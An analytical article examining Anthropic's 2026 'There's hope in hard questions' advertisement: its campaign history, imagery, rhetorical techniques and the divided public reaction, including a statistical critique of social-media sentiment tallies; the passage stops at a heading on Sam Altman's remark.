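# Anthropic's "There's hope in hard questions" advertisement and the argument over it

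## The companies, the campaign and the order of events

"There's hope in hard questions" is a 90-second advertisement that Anthropic, an American artificial intelligence company, released on 9 July 2026. Members of the public speak over a series of photographs, first about what they fear from AI and then about what they hope for. The film is part of the Hard Questions initiative, which also includes a website, a call for people to send in their questions, and a promise to report on what the company does about them. That weekend the film ran on television during a World Cup quarter-final. By the following Monday, people were mocking it on the social network X, including Sam Altman, the head of Anthropic's rival OpenAI.

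### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic makes Claude, a large language model, which is a program trained on enormous quantities of text to answer questions, write prose and software, and work through tasks in ordinary language. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, which does the same kind of work and has long been better known. Axios' *Anthropic launches first brand campaign for Claude* (2025) described OpenAI as dominating the consumer market and Anthropic as strong in selling to businesses. In a launch text from that month, reproduced in Creative Salon's *Anthropic Positions 'Claude' as the Problem Solver's AI Of Choice*, Anthropic reported more than 300,000 business customers, up from fewer than 1,000 two years before. Ten months later, Landymore's *New Anthropic Ad Implies AI Could Kill Us All* (2026), an article for the technology site Futurism, called Anthropic the world's most valuable AI startup. Anthropic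 was therefore no longer a small challenger by the time of the film, though many television viewers may still have known ChatGPT and not Claude.

Seven OpenAI researchers, among them the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, left to found Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, according to TechRadar's *'I thought it was satire'* (2026). Anthropic says the seven left because they wanted to build powerful AI that would also be safe. Landymore calls that story part of the company's "mythology". The word is unkind, but it fits how Anthropic uses the story, since the 2025 launch text retells the departure from OpenAI to explain an advertising slogan.

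The two companies also compete directly for customers. In February, Fortune (2026) noted that both had released new flagship models in the same week, and saw the competition shifting from technical scores towards market share and users' opinions of each company. Advertising matters more in that kind of competition than it did when buyers mostly compared test results.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. It holds that status under Delaware law, which requires such a company to name its public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named benefit. The statute lets them decide how much weight to give each. At least every two years, the company must report to its shareholders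 on how it has promoted the benefit, but it need not publish the report, and only shareholders with a sizeable stake can sue over how the directors balance these interests. In practice, the law protects directors well if they put the purpose ahead of profit but does little to make them do so.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation matters here because the company built its case for the initiative on it. Its announcement of 9 July, *Inviting hard questions* (2026), describes Anthropic's mission as being to "secure the benefits of advanced AI models and mitigate their risks", and says this requires understanding what the public hopes and fears. The initiative's website, *There's hope in hard questions*, adds that as a public benefit corporation Anthropic does this work "in the open". The promise to report to the general public is voluntary, since Delaware law requires only the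 statement to shareholders. The for-profit arm of Anthropic's rival OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, in October 2025.

Anthropic also points to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the power to choose some of the company's directors. Anthropic says the trust provides "impartial oversight" of the company's mission.

### Brand advertising and "Keep thinking"

Some advertisements demonstrate a product feature. In *AI might finally have its first good ad campaign*, an analysis for the Independent, Griffin recalls an Apple advertisement for its AI features in which the actor Bella Ramsey asks a phone for the name of a person they have met before. Apple later admitted that the feature would not arrive in time, and the advertisement came down. Brand advertising is meant to shape how people see a company, so viewers who want to test its message have to look at how the company behaves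 rather than try a feature.

AI companies had done little brand advertising before 2025. Griffin thinks they had not needed to. Their public message had mostly been that AI would upend people's lives or end them, and their real business was a race to build the largest data centres and models. He compares them to motorway planners, who don't need to advertise as car makers do because drivers will end up on the motorway anyway. But people do object to motorways, and by July 2026 they were objecting to data centres too. TechRadar judged that companies like Anthropic would have to work hard to keep the support of both users and governments. On that view, an AI company's brand advertising has an audience well beyond its possible customers, which helps explain why one would pay to show football viewers a film that doesn't demonstrate a product.

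Anthropic's first brand campaign, "Keep thinking", began on 18 September 2025. The company spent several million dollars on it and hired Mother, an independent advertising agency, to create it. More About Advertising's *Mother wins Anthropic and urges us to ‘keep thinking’* described the agency's task as persuading people to be excited about AI rather than frightened by it. Axios reported that the campaign ran in several countries, appearing during sports broadcasts, on Netflix and Hulu, in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal, on outdoor sites in a dozen cities, and through influencers and podcasters. Axios also recalled a five-second Super Bowl advertisement from the year before that had done little to explain what Claude was, so the launch text was not quite right to call the campaign Anthropic's first paid advertising of any kind.

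The centrepiece was another 90-second film. It opens with a falling piano, a city blackout and an ambulance speeding through the streets, while a voice repeats "There's never been a worse time". Creative Bloq's *Claude’s new ad is a refreshing take on AI branding* describes the word "problem" flashing on the screen. Then the music cuts out and the refrain changes to its opposite, that there has never been a better time to have a problem or to solve one. The film is a clear example of brand advertising, with little about Claude's abilities. D&AD's *Keep Thinking*, a page on the campaign from the British design and advertising association, describes the work as "Not an explanation of what Claude does" but an attempt to capture how thinking feels.

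People already disagreed about that first campaign in ways that recurred in 2026. Griffin thought it might be the first good advertisement for AI, because it gave people a plain reason to want the technology. Mother Jones (2026), the American magazine, called it "pseudo-humanist" and argued that campaigns with an indie-film look make generative AI seem cosy when it is predatory. The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara told the magazine it could hardly be a coincidence that advertisements making AI use look normal were appearing just as people were saying how abnormal they found it.

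"There's hope in hard questions" continues this campaign. It has the same length and the same turn from dark to light, and TechRadar mentions that it ends on the old tagline, "keep thinking". The film's title is a new line used alongside that tagline. Between the earlier advertisement and this one, in February 2026, Anthropic used the same campaign for Super Bowl advertisements that mocked OpenAI's decision to put advertising into ChatGPT, as Famous Campaigns' *Claude campaign imagines a dystopian ad-filled future* (2026) reported. The Super Bowl advertisements won the Film Grand Prix, a top prize at the advertising industry's festival in Cannes, in June, so Mother had just had a success with the same client when it released the new film.

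AI plays a different role in each of the two 90-second films. When the first came out, Felix Richter, Mother's global chief creative officer, said that it "reframes AI as the solution rather than another threat". It presented Claude as a help with the world's problems. In the 2026 film, AI itself is among the things people fear, and the hope comes from asking questions about it. That is a riskier message for a company selling AI to put on television, and much of the later argument is about whether it was candour or an advertising technique.

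Most of the main companies behind the film carried over too. Creative Salon's *Anthropic takes on AI's hardest questions* credits Mother with the creative work, Initiative with planning and buying the advertising space, and Mother-Made with production. Both that article and Creative Moment's *Anthropic asks the hard questions, but has it built your trust?* name Myles McAuliffe as the director. Daniel Wolfe had directed the 2025 film. STALKR, a picture research firm, found much of the photography and negotiated its licences. STALKR's *Anthropic Asks Some Hard Questions* (2026) describes several rounds of research with Mother's London office that helped shape the film's look and message. The credits list the brand as Claude, although the announcement came from Anthropic and concerns the company's public duties far more than its product.

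### June to November 2026

On 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls, the rules on which technologies may leave the country, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July (Lawfare, "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", October 2026). The film appeared eight days later, while Anthropic was still a private company. The company listed on the stock market on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record (Associated Press, "Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever", November 2026).

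Anthropic's quarrel with Washington began before June. Fast Company Middle East's *Advertising isn’t the answer to Anthropic’s hard questions*, by the advertising journalist Jeff Beer, reports that Anthropic sued the Trump administration in March after the government labelled it a supply chain risk, and that OpenAI then won a government contract of its own. Beer says the lawsuit and the February advertisements helped make Anthropic look like the "good guy" of the industry. In June the company also wrote that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI. Viewers who had followed these events already had a settled opinion of the company, for or against, when they saw the film, but most people watching football presumably had not followed them.

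Anthropic published its announcement and put the film online on Thursday 9 July. The advertising trade press covered it first. Ad Age's *Anthropic invites the hard questions about AI in latest Claude campaign* (2026) appeared the same day and linked the film to Anthropic's collection of public concerns and its promise of a follow-up. The article described the film more than it praised it, but STALKR, a firm that worked on the film and had an interest in reporting praise, later said that Ad Age had ranked it first among its five top creative campaigns. STALKR also reported features in two more trade titles, Little Black Book and Shots. On Friday morning, Hall (2026), in *Mother’s new Anthropic ad*, called the film "pretty captivating", approved of the upbeat ending and gave it 8 on the creative scale of the trade site More About Advertising. The verdicts of 9 and 10 July show that the film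 impressed the trade, but they are weak evidence about anyone else because these reviewers write for people who make advertising.

The film was shown during the World Cup quarter-final between Argentina and Switzerland on Saturday, 11 July. Accounts that give the date as 9 July have confused the broadcast with the online release. Landymore says it aired during that match "over the weekend", and Skretta (2026), in *World Cup KC*, reports that Argentina won 3-1 after extra time in Kansas City on Saturday night. STALKR wrote on 14 July that the film was "airing extensively during the World Cup", which suggests several broadcasts, but it is unclear whether the quarter-final was the first. By the end of the match, the film had reached a mass audience that had not gone looking for it.

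The mockery that the press picked up came two days after the match. The ID number of a post on X encodes when it was posted. Altman posted his remark that he had taken the film for satire at about 8.20 in the evening, US Eastern time, on Monday 13 July. The viral joke about the film's gravestones that Landymore quotes followed some 40 minutes later. Landymore reverses the order, giving the joke first and then "even" Altman joining in. Other people may well have jeered over the weekend, but Altman's post came before the joke, and some of the attention that the mockery drew may have been attention to him as a rival chief executive.

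General news coverage began the next day. Landymore's article came out on the afternoon of Tuesday 14 July, and by then The Atlantic had also run a piece on the film, according to STALKR. TechRadar followed on Friday 17 July with a headline that opened with Altman's words. Readers who had missed the film on television could therefore first learn of it from a competitor's joke, eight days after mostly favourable coverage in the trade press.

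## What the film shows and says

The gravestones in the viral joke come from the first half of the film, where a shot of a cemetery follows a question about who would stop AI if someone had to. The shot is very short, and most of what people read into it came from the surrounding voices and images.

### From the burning house to the sea

The film is a montage of brief shots with no story connecting them. The shots are mostly still photographs, which STALKR says range from candid snapshots to photojournalism to "outright provocative imagery". *Anthropic’s new Claude film bets on “hard questions” as a brand stance*, an article on the marketing site ContentGrip, describes some as grainy and home-made and others as crisp. Creative Moment admired how stark pictures stand out against black backgrounds.

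The film's speakers each say about one line, and Anthropic says they are people it has spoken with. The initiative's website introduces some of Anthropic's interviewees more fully. Kamille, a substitute teacher and tattoo artist who waited six years to learn the cause of a chronic illness, asks whether AI will speed up medical diagnosis. The film's lines are too short for such stories, so viewers hear a fear or a hope without the reason for it.

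Reports of the running time differ. STALKR, which worked on the film, gives 90 seconds. Orosa, in *Anthropic Opens the Floor for the Public*, gives 90 minutes, evidently meaning seconds. Only ContentGrip calls it a two-minute film, probably rounding up, and it doesn't mention a second cut. The only other hint of a second version is that Creative Moment and ContentGrip end the brakes question with "if we really need to", while Landymore and Fast Company Middle East leave out "really". Careless transcription would explain that difference equally well. Anthropic may have trimmed the film for some television slots, as advertisers often do, but Landymore treats the World Cup commercial and the online film as the same thing, and there is no good evidence of two versions with different content.

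The film opens on a sharp piano note and a house on fire. Landymore thought a viewer could have taken it for a public service announcement. Visie's unsigned catalogue entry, *Hope in Hard Questions*, also lists a child absorbed in a phone in the dark, apparently early in the film. The film then shows a crowded road junction, with graphics tracking people's faces, and a voice asks, "Can AI be trusted?" Another voice asks, "Who's going to hit the brakes if we need to?", and the film cuts to hundreds of headstones.

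The Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper, describes two more images, a homeless person asleep in the street and workers in what looks like a mine. It lists the homeless person between the scanned crowd and the headstones. If the list follows the film's order, that person appears at about the time of the brakes question. The workers come after the headstones, so they might appear near the film's question about work, though the newspaper doesn't connect the two.

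The other early lines are broader complaints. In ContentGrip's transcription, one speaker asks, "Wait a minute, why do we have to have this stuff?" Hall used a version of the line as her headline. Another speaker asks how to be sure that the results will benefit "the majority of people". Creative Moment's staff discussed that question at a meeting, since a plan that helps most people can still treat the rest wrongly. The last fear that Fast Company Middle East quotes is about what it means to work if AI "ends up taking almost all of the jobs".

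About halfway through, the questions become hopeful. One speaker wonders whether AI could help people "stop feeling misunderstood", and another whether it could strengthen ties between neighbors. A third asks whether it could make her "a better teacher and a better mom". Another speaker guesses, "Maybe it will cure some great things". One expresses a milder fear than those earlier in the film, in a line Orosa quotes, "We don't want to lose the most beautiful parts of life". Fast Company Middle East's list ends with "What if we started to be more human again?" In the closing shot, a person looks out to sea while the title, "There's hope in hard questions", appears on the screen. The film ends with the tagline "keep thinking".

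The pictures in this half are harder to match to the voices. Orosa mentions forests, and TechRadar mentions laboratory researchers and racks of hard drives, but neither says which lines they accompany. The researchers would fit the remark about cures. Landymore and The Free Press Journal describe the dark pictures one by one but almost none of the hopeful ones, so readers who knew the film only from the news had a bleaker idea of it than people who watched it to the end.

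Orosa also says the film includes questions about who sets the rules for AI and whether AI puts children's futures at risk. These closely resemble the questions at the top of Anthropic's written announcement and probably come from there. In the announcement, Anthropic words the question about children hopefully, asking whether AI can give them a better future.

The film's two halves differ in scale as well as mood. The fears are about "we", most people or almost all jobs, while the hopes, apart from the cures, are mostly about a single life or a neighbourhood. None of the hopeful lines that reviewers quote addresses the earlier questions of who might hit the brakes or how people would live without jobs.

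### The headstones

Film editors have long known that a shot takes on meaning from the shots next to it, and they call this the Kuleshov effect. Around 1920 the Soviet director Lev Kuleshov is supposed to have joined the same shot of an actor's blank face to shots of a bowl of soup, a coffin and, in the usual telling, a reclining woman. Audiences are said to have seen hunger, then grief, then desire in the face, and to have admired the acting. The footage is lost, and attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. Stephen Prince and Wayne Hensley found little sign of the effect in 1992, while Daniel Barratt and colleagues found in 2016 that viewers did tend to read the face to match the shot beside it.

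A spoken sentence can shape what a shot means, as a neighbouring shot can, but more precisely. The French critic Roland Barthes argued in the 1960s that a caption picks out one of the many things a photograph might mean. Over a crowd of scanned faces, "Can AI be trusted?" becomes a question about who is watching, though in another setting it could be about a chatbot that gets its facts wrong. Only the voices connect the burning house, the sleeper and the mine with AI, since nothing visible in those shots does.

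The effect is strongest with the headstones. On its own, the brakes question is about responsibility, and someone could answer it by naming a regulator or a company's board. Neither the question nor a photograph of a cemetery implies by itself that people will die if nobody stops AI. Viewers supply that thought because they assume the editor had a reason for the cut and look for one. In Landymore's account, the cut comes after the question, so the headstones appear where an answer would, which makes the inference easier. If the next picture had been a parliament, the same question would have seemed to be about government.

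Landymore's own interpretation is that Anthropic was acknowledging the fear that AI could kill us all. The shot does seem to be about AI killing people, because the voices have been discussing AI and the last one before the graves appear raises the possibility that it might need stopping. The viral joke's author also understood the shot as a comment on stopping "a dangerously powerful superintelligence", meaning an AI far more capable than any human. But the shot doesn't imply that everyone dies, since someone survived to bury the dead. Anthropic's announcement doesn't mention extinction either. Its closest passages are a question about whether AI makes the world more dangerous and an account of people's worry about its abilities falling "into the wrong hands". Either danger could kill many people without ending humanity.

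The shot could also refer to the past. The people under those stones are already dead, and AI did not kill them, so the picture may be a reminder of earlier disasters that nobody stopped. That reading would fit with the fire, the sleeper and the mine, which all show troubles that people had long before AI. It is also compatible with the more obvious meaning, since past failures to stop in time are a reason to expect another. But viewers seem less likely to have understood the shot this way, because they would have had to supply the history themselves in the moment it was on screen, whereas the voices had already raised the subject of AI.

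If the graves are soldiers' graves, they also bring war to mind. Visie's unsigned catalogue entry calls the place a "vast military cemetery", but that is weak evidence. Landymore's article mentions only a cemetery, and its picture caption calls the stones American. Neither source names the cemetery, and the description would fit many national cemeteries in the United States. A military cemetery would make it easier to think of AI in weapons, especially just after a picture of surveillance. Viewers may make that association, but Anthropic's announcement doesn't raise the subject.

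It would also sharpen the complaint that Anthropic was borrowing the war dead for effect. That complaint could be justified whichever meaning is correct, because it is about where the shot gets its force. The people in the graves died for reasons that had nothing to do with AI. If they were soldiers, their country buried them in those rows to honour them. An AI company then briefly showed the rows to unsettle people watching football. A drawing or a film set could have made the same point without using anyone's actual grave.

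The reported criticism was mostly less specific. The Free Press Journal says that several social media users asked why the tombstones were there, and that others found their pairing with the narration gloomy when it should have invited discussion. The viral joke comes closer to the objection about the dead. Its humour depends on the mismatch between the number of graves and the time they are shown: "we show 300 American gravestones for half a second". The joke's figures are not measurements.

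The use of real graves can reasonably be defended. News photographers take pictures of cemeteries, and documentary makers use them without asking the families. For someone who believes that AI could kill large numbers of people, graves are the literal subject, and a softer picture would be evasive. This defence is strongest if the shot clearly means that AI could kill. If the meaning is vaguer, the graves look more like a way of setting a mood, and using real ones in an advertisement is harder to justify.

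Neither Anthropic nor Mother answered Fast Company Middle East's request for comment on the film. The closest thing to an explanation is STALKR's remark that the images were there "to elicit questions from the viewer". That aim would justify almost any striking picture, so it doesn't explain why this one had to show a cemetery. STALKR negotiated licences for the photographs, but permission from their owners has no bearing on whether the use was respectful.

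### Asserting, implying and asking

Someone who asserts something presents it as true and has to answer for it if it turns out to be false. Someone who implies it leads the audience to the same thought without stating it, and someone who only asks a question hasn't put forward any answer. The philosopher Paul Grice pointed out that a speaker can usually cancel this kind of implication without self-contradiction. Anthropic could do so with the headstones by saying it had past wars in mind, and nothing in the film would contradict it.

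Most of the film's lines are questions. "Can AI be trusted?" is neither true nor false, so nobody can show that Anthropic was wrong to broadcast it as a matter of fact. But to understand the question, viewers have to consider that the answer might be no, and that can be enough to leave an impression. In 1981 the psychologist Daniel Wegner and colleagues gave people invented headlines about political candidates. A headline that asked whether a candidate had done something disreputable left readers with nearly as bad an opinion as one that said so. But Wegner's readers knew nothing else about the candidates, while most television viewers already have some opinion of AI, so a question in an advertisement probably affects them less.

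The hopeful half also avoids making promises. One speaker asks whether AI could make her a better teacher, and the remark about cures begins with "maybe". The line about jobs starts with "if". Anthropic can therefore raise the possibility of both mass unemployment and medical breakthroughs without forecasting either.

Some of the questions contain assumptions that a viewer can accept without noticing. "Why do we have to have this stuff?" implies that we do have to have it. The speaker means it as a protest, but the wording presents AI as inevitable, when the company paying for the advertisement is one of those choosing to build it. ContentGrip's *Anthropic turns AI skepticism into brand strategy* advises marketers to avoid making AI sound inevitable, and praises the film without mentioning this line. "What if we started to be more human again?" implies that we have become less human. The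 brakes question implies that there are brakes, and its "we" leaves unclear whether the people who need to stop are the ones able to do so.

Because members of the public are speaking, Anthropic can also defend the film by saying that it only passed on what people told it, and as far as anyone knows that is true of the words. But Anthropic and Mother chose which lines to use, from research that the company says drew on more than 120,000 people, and which pictures to put beside them, including the scanned crowd and the headstones. They also chose to put hope after fear. If hope came first, the same lines and pictures would make a warning. In their actual order, they suggest that the hopes outweigh the fears, although no speaker is quoted as saying so. In its announcement, Anthropic says people still wonder whether the hopes outweigh the fears.

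None of the quoted lines mentions Anthropic, either. One X user, whose post Landymore reproduces, supplied the missing question, "can Anthropic be trusted?" This is a fair point about the film's wording, because people can check whether a particular company keeps its word, but no one company can answer for AI in general.

Anthropic asserts very little in its own name in the film. "Keep thinking" is an instruction, which leaves only the title's claim that there is hope in hard questions. That places the hope in asking them, and doesn't claim that AI is safe or that Anthropic has the answers. Landymore also hears an assurance that viewers' worries are valid and that the company's leaders lie awake over them. That is a natural reading of an ad paid for by the company that makes the technology, but this too is only implied. Anthropic makes firmer commitments that don't appear in the commercial.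 In the announcement, it says of people's questions, "It's our job to address them", and on its website it says that it "exists to answer" the hardest of them.

The film makes no product claim. The reviewers report no demonstration of Claude, no comparison with ChatGPT and nothing about what the model can do. The film therefore gives viewers no evidence of how well Claude works, whether or not they believe or like it. The wider campaign does direct people to the product. ContentGrip's second article notes that it encourages people to keep asking their questions about AI through Claude, and according to the website, Anthropic builds Claude so that people and organisations can answer their own questions.

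## How divided opinion was, and how far that can be known

The two best-known verdicts on the film came from comments under the video on YouTube. Nield (2026) quoted both in the title of *Either 'profoundly beautiful' or 'dystopian marketing slop'*, the TechRadar article that also carried Altman's remark. The comments are evidence that at least one person admired the film and at least one despised it, but they don't establish how many people agreed with either, because journalists pick the most quotable comments and YouTube by default puts those that draw the most response at the top.

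TechRadar's two headlines for the article give different impressions of how divided opinion was. One, which appears when someone shares the link on Facebook and many other sites, quotes both phrases and describes opinion as divided. The other, used as the page title, on Apple News and for links shared on X, leaves out the admirer and describes the film as "getting widely blasted for being 'dystopian marketing slop'". Publishers often write different headlines for different sites, so this need not be underhand. But the second headline presents one commenter's wording as the opinion of a crowd, and search engines usually show that headline because it is the page title.

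The Free Press Journal was inconsistent within one article. It reported near the top that the film had stirred debate "rather than drawing praise", but said at the end that some viewers appreciated the message. It called the reactions mixed, which is probably right, but "mixed" could describe a nine-to-one split in either direction.

### Whether "slop" fits

"Slop" is an old word for kitchen waste and pig feed. In about 2024 people online began to use it for machine-made text and pictures. The dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster chose it as its word of the year for 2025, defining it as low-quality digital content, usually produced in quantity with AI. "Dystopian" had also been used before in arguments about AI advertising. Creative Bloq's admiring review of Anthropic's 2025 advertisement used it to describe a billboard by another company, Artisan.

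The film fits the dictionary definition badly because it was not mass-produced. It has a human director, Myles McAuliffe, and STALKR says that clearing the photographs took "extensive licensing negotiations", which pictures from an image generator don't require. The credits don't rule out some use of AI, since a human director can use AI tools and STALKR claims to have found only "much of" the imagery.

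The commenter who wrote "marketing slop" may not have meant that AI made the film. Many people now use "slop" for anything that strikes them as formulaic or insincere, whoever made it. In that sense the word is a judgement about taste and motive. Having a human director doesn't disprove it, because agencies were making glossy, hollow films long before image generators existed.

### Trade press, social media and general press

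People who write about advertising mostly liked the film. Hall scored it 8 but was ironic about the wider campaign. She expected some "x-rated" questions on the website, and compared the site to a giant version of a newspaper's comments section. She also thought Mother might have started the longest-running campaign in history, unless people tired of thinking about AI and accepted whatever the technology companies sent them.

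Creative Moment called the film "a damn good ad" but warned that humility is often a way of selling. Its examples were Volkswagen's "Think Small", which presented a car's small size as an advantage when Americans admired big cars, and the apology KFC published after running out of chicken in Britain. The reviewer had seen AI improve medical scans and found the film's medical hopes powerful, but expected other people's responses to vary with their own experience. That is a sensible guess about why viewers disagreed. Someone whose colleagues had just been replaced by software would presumably react to the line about jobs differently from someone whose scan a computer had helped to read.

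The trade still approved of the film after the mockery on X. Creative Salon's *work of the week 16th july 2026* (2026) included it in a list published three days after Altman's post. In August, Ferri (2026), in *Claude vende i dubbi sull'intelligenza artificiale* for the Italian trade site Spot and Web, called the film a courageous choice but had reservations. Ferri's headline describes fear turning into a brand strategy.

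There are reasons to discount these verdicts somewhat. A list of the week's best work includes only work its editors like, so it cannot show disapproval. Trade reviewers also tend to judge how well a film does its job, and a viewer can think a film is skilful and still resent its purpose. When STALKR wrote on 14 July of "widespread acclaim", its examples of praise all came from the trade press.

The advertising writer Jeff Beer was much less pleased. In Fast Company Middle East, he wrote that many people found the questions "a bit rich" from a company leading the way into AI at such speed, though he thought the questions were compelling. He quoted an Instagram commenter who called the film's hopeful second half an attempt to "dupe people", when the gloom of the first half was "Claude's business model". The commenter objected to the company's business, so a better-made film would not have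 answered the objection.

Beer concluded that the negative reaction was "not based in the ad itself". He compared it with the investor Mark Cuban's argument in June that people's anger about data centres isn't only about data centres. Beer also cited a report that employers gave AI as the reason for 43% of American job cuts in May. If he is right, almost any advertisement from Anthropic that month would have met similar hostility, and the complaints are better evidence of attitudes to the industry than of opinions about the film.

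Beer's explanation accounts well for the Instagram comment, but only partly for the complaints in The Free Press Journal. Those viewers objected to the tombstones and the gloomy pictures, and some might have accepted the same questions over different photographs. The explanation also does not easily account for the YouTube admirer, who found an advertisement from the same unpopular industry beautiful.

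Most of the reactions on X that the press reported were jeers, several of them from people in or near the technology business. One user, who goes by "terminally online engineer", applied the film's question about trust to Anthropic itself. Landymore shared the suspicion and described the company as "putting on its most concerned face" to pass for the industry's good guys.

Fortune (2026) argued in August that Anthropic's warnings about risk had worked on engineers, safety researchers, business customers and investors, who took them as a sign of diligence. It suggested that the same warnings might be driving ordinary users away when addressed to everyone, as in the film. On this theory, the film reassured insiders and put off the public. Yet some of the loudest mockery came from insiders. A handful of X accounts can't represent all engineers, though, and business customers rarely say publicly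 what they think of a supplier's advertising. Fortune's theory may therefore still hold for business customers, even if it is wrong about the engineers who post.

General news outlets mostly reported other people's reactions, so their articles add little to the count. Wright's Gizmodo article, *Anthropic Says the House Is on Fire* (2026), instead contrasted American with Chinese marketing as a guide to the public mood in each country. Marketing is better evidence of what companies believe about the public mood than of the mood itself. Anthropic had studied people's fears before making the film, and the burning house reflects that research and the agency's judgement. It doesn't show how viewers felt about the house once they saw it.

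Opinion therefore split within audiences as well as between them. YouTube commenters disagreed with one another, and so did people who write about advertising for a living. Those writers leaned towards praise, while the quoted posts on X leaned towards scorn. Beer's one commenter is the only evidence from Instagram, which is too little to show whether opinion there was split. Some of the disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because "profoundly beautiful" describes how the film looks and feels, while the complaint about duping people concerns whether it is honest. Creative Moment's reviewer, for example, admired the film and was suspicious of its technique in the same article.

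### What the tallies of X posts can show

All of these reactions came from people who chose to speak up, and people with strong feelings are more likely to do so than people with mild ones. A comment thread can therefore make an audience look more divided than it is. Nan Hu, Paul Pavlou and Jie Zhang showed this effect with product reviews in 2006. Amazon reviews often clustered at the two ends of the scale, but when the researchers had everyone in a group rate a music album that had divided Amazon's reviewers, most of the ratings fell in the middle.

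The closest thing to a measurement of opinion on X is a set of tallies of posts about the film, published by the news site Digg. They were 34.2% positive from 100 visible reactions, 48.5% from 16 and 16.7% from 13. None of these percentages matches a whole number of reactions, so they are less exact than the decimals make them look.

| Visible reactions | Share positive | Reactions that share would equal | Range if the sample were random |
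|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 34.2% | 34.2 | about 25% to 43% |
| 16 | 48.5% | 7.8 | about 24% to 73% |
| 13 | 16.7% | 2.2 | about 5% to 44% |

The percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of visible posts, so they are not simple counts of those posts. If Digg left neutral posts out of the total, 16.7% could be two posts out of 12, but the middle figure would remain unexplained because no count out of 16 or fewer posts gives 48.5%. The smallest total that does is 33. Digg may have included posts that it did not display, given more weight to posts with more readers, or averaged scores that software assigned to each post, and each method would measure something different.

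Even if Digg had drawn the posts at random, samples this small would give only rough estimates of opinion, as the last column of the table shows. For a random sample of *n* people in which a share *p* is positive, the usual margin of error is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95 samples in 100 will fall within that distance of the true share. The margin is about 9 percentage points for the 100 reactions and about 24 for the 16. With only 13 reactions and so low a positive share, the formula gives a lower limit below zero, so the table uses a better approximation, the Wilson interval. The three ranges overlap between 25% and 43%, so a single true share of, say, 35% could have produced all three tallies, and there would be no reason to think that opinion differed between them.

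But the posts were not a random sample, and the formula doesn't account for that. Suppose a million people saw the film and 600,000 of them liked it. If one admirer in a thousand posted about it, they would write 600 favourable posts. If the other 400,000 viewers were three times as likely to post, they would write 1,200. A perfect count of all 1,800 posts would find 33% positive, close to the 34.2% in Digg's largest tally, even though 60% of viewers liked the film. The error could also run the other way. If admirers were twice as likely to post as everyone else, a tally of 34.2% would mean that only about 21% of viewers liked it.

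Collecting more posts doesn't fix this. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* sent out about ten million ballots on the presidential election, received more than two million back, and predicted that Alf Landon would beat Franklin Roosevelt. Roosevelt won all but two states. The political scientist Peverill Squire later used a 1937 survey to show that the magazine's mailing list leaned towards Landon, but that the poll would still have predicted the right winner if everyone on the list had replied.

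People on X also read one another's posts before writing their own. In an experiment published in 2013, Lev Muchnik, Sinan Aral and Sean Taylor gave randomly chosen comments on a news site a single early vote in favour, and those comments ended with scores about 25% higher on average. An early vote against had no such lasting effect, because other users corrected it. The experiment gives some reason to doubt that a hundred reactions are a hundred independent opinions, but it doesn't support the idea that a few early negative reactions turned everyone else against the film.

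Digg's tallies are therefore good evidence of what Digg displayed but of little else, though they make it unlikely that posters on X were unanimous. Probably the great majority of people who saw the film during the football never wrote about it, and the tallies are almost no evidence of what those people thought.

### What an audience test would measure

Advertising researchers avoid much of this problem by choosing who answers. System1, a British testing company, typically shows an advertisement to about 150 people and asks what emotion they feel as they watch. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points, only slightly better than a random sample the size of Digg's hundred reactions. The advantage is that people on a testing company's panel volunteered to watch advertisements in general, rather than responding because a particular one delighted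 or enraged them, so people who are bored or indifferent are counted too.

Neither System1 nor its American competitor iSpot appears to have published a test of this film. iSpot did test "Problems", a 30-second advertisement from Anthropic's 2025 campaign, on American viewers aged 16 to 49. These viewers found it to be mainly about its visual presentation, as viewers had with OpenAI's first Super Bowl advertisement for ChatGPT. That result doesn't show how viewers would respond to the 2026 film, which had different pictures and a far darker opening. But such tests let a company compare ordinary viewers' answers to the same questions about two rivals' work, which posts on X don't allow.

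Another research firm, MarketCast, measured which advertisements people remembered from the tournament. *The Brands That Cracked World Cup Advertising Effectiveness* (2026) ranks the top 15 English-language advertisements in the final, from Red Bull at 19 points to Nike at 5. Anthropic is not on the list, but it is unclear whether its film ran during the final, so its absence is not evidence that viewers forgot it.

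MarketCast says that football has few natural pauses and that most of the advertising went into drink breaks of two minutes and ten seconds. It argues that viewers would rather be watching the game during these breaks, so a demanding advertisement is the most likely to lose them. The full 90-second film would fill more than two-thirds of a break, and viewers have to follow a string of unconnected voices and pictures. If MarketCast is right, many viewers may have had no opinion of the film because they weren't paying attention.

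A high score from MarketCast would not have shown whether people liked Anthropic's film. MarketCast's *July 2026 Top Ads* (2026) defines its measure as the percentage of viewers who remember both what was in an advertisement and which brand paid for it. A viewer who was disgusted by the headstones but remembered them and connected them with Claude would therefore raise the score. The July article doesn't discuss Anthropic's film, but it praises a Nike advertisement with a similar structure, which begins with Americans' doubts about their football team and then argues against them. The Nike advertisement scored 17 points, so people can remember an advertisement that opens with the audience's doubts.

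Anthropic or Mother may have tested the film privately, as large advertisers often do. Mother did release results for February's Super Bowl advertisements on Creativebrief's *Anthropic*, a page about its work for the company. The agency reports a total reach of 8.3 billion, roughly the world's population, which suggests that it counted the same people many times. It also reports "94% positive/neutral sentiment". The share of positive responses matters most here, and it can't be worked out from the combined figure, which would be the same if 5% of responses were positive and 89% neutral.

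## Sam Altman's remark and what a rival's opinion is worth

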